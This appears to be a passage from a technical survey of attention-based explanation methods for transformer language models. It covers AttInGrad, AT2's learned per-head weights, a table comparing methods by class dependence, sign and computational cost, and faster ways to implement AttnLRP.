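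AttInGrad may nevertheless find relevant words better than either of the methods it combines. According to *The Anatomy of Evidence*, it had the best faithfulness and plausibility in a comparison with gradient-based and perturbation-based methods. Edin and colleagues report that their full approach produces explanations at least as good as those of a model trained on marked evidence, without needing the markings. This saves a lot of work in hospitals, where marking evidence requires medical training.

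### Learning which heads to trust

All the methods that add relevance or gradients need a backward pass through the model. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, avoid this by learning once how much each head's weights say about the model's behavior. Their method, AT2, scores a passage s as

score of s = Σ θ_h × (attention of head h to s)

The sum runs over all heads in all layers, and θ_h is a trained number for each head. The attention to a passage is the total weight on its tokens, averaged over the tokens of the model's response.

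To train these numbers, Cohen-Wang and colleagues remove random passages from many example texts and record how the probability of the model's original response changes. They then choose the numbers that make the scores best predict these changes. Explaining a new response then requires only a weighted sum of attention weights that the model has already computed.

In one example, the model has to find a player's shortest field goal in a football report. A head in layer 19 attended to the three relevant distances, 27, 21 and 25 yards, while two other heads attended to apparently unrelated passages. A plain average would have mixed all three heads. In tests, AT2 did about as well as methods that repeatedly remove passages from the text being explained, and was several times faster. It was also accurate for models where averaging the heads worked badly. Using AT2's scores to remove unimportant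 passages improved the models' answers on a set of questions that require several facts.

AT2 reintroduces a form of class-independence. Suppose a language model judges a comment with the single token "toxic" or "harmless". The model computes the attention weights before it chooses this token, and the head coefficients are the same for every text, so AT2 gives identical scores for both answers. In longer responses, the weights can depend on the words already generated. AT2 is therefore better suited to finding the sources of a written answer than to explaining why a classifier preferred one label.

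### Signs, classes and cost

The methods differ most clearly in what their scores can express and how much computation they need.

| Method | Depends on the class | Can be negative | Cost per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | No | No | Combining stored weights |
| Chefer and colleagues | Yes | No | Backward pass for the class |
| LRP, fixed weights | Yes | Yes | Backward pass for the class |
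| AttnLRP | Yes | Yes | Backward pass for the class |
| AttInGrad | Yes | No | Backward pass for the class |
| AT2 | Only through earlier words of the response | Yes, if a coefficient is negative | Weighted sum, after training once |

Removing tokens one at a time from a 1,000-token text would take about 1,000 runs of the model, whereas AttnLRP needs the equivalent of two forward passes and one backward pass when it uses a standard memory-saving technique. AttnLRP has also become easier to implement. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* shows how to get the same scores by changing a few operations and then computing gradient × input, which was 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original software. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies LRP to the record of operations that common software keeps for computing gradients, so developers do not have to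 write a new version for each model.

Faithfulness is harder to compare because the tests used different models, tasks and measures. A moderator with a BERT classifier could start with AttnLRP, which can show words that count against "toxic" and did well on BERT in the verb test. But the GPT-2 results are a reason to compare it with fixed-weight LRP on the comments being moderated, for example by deleting the words each method ranks highest.
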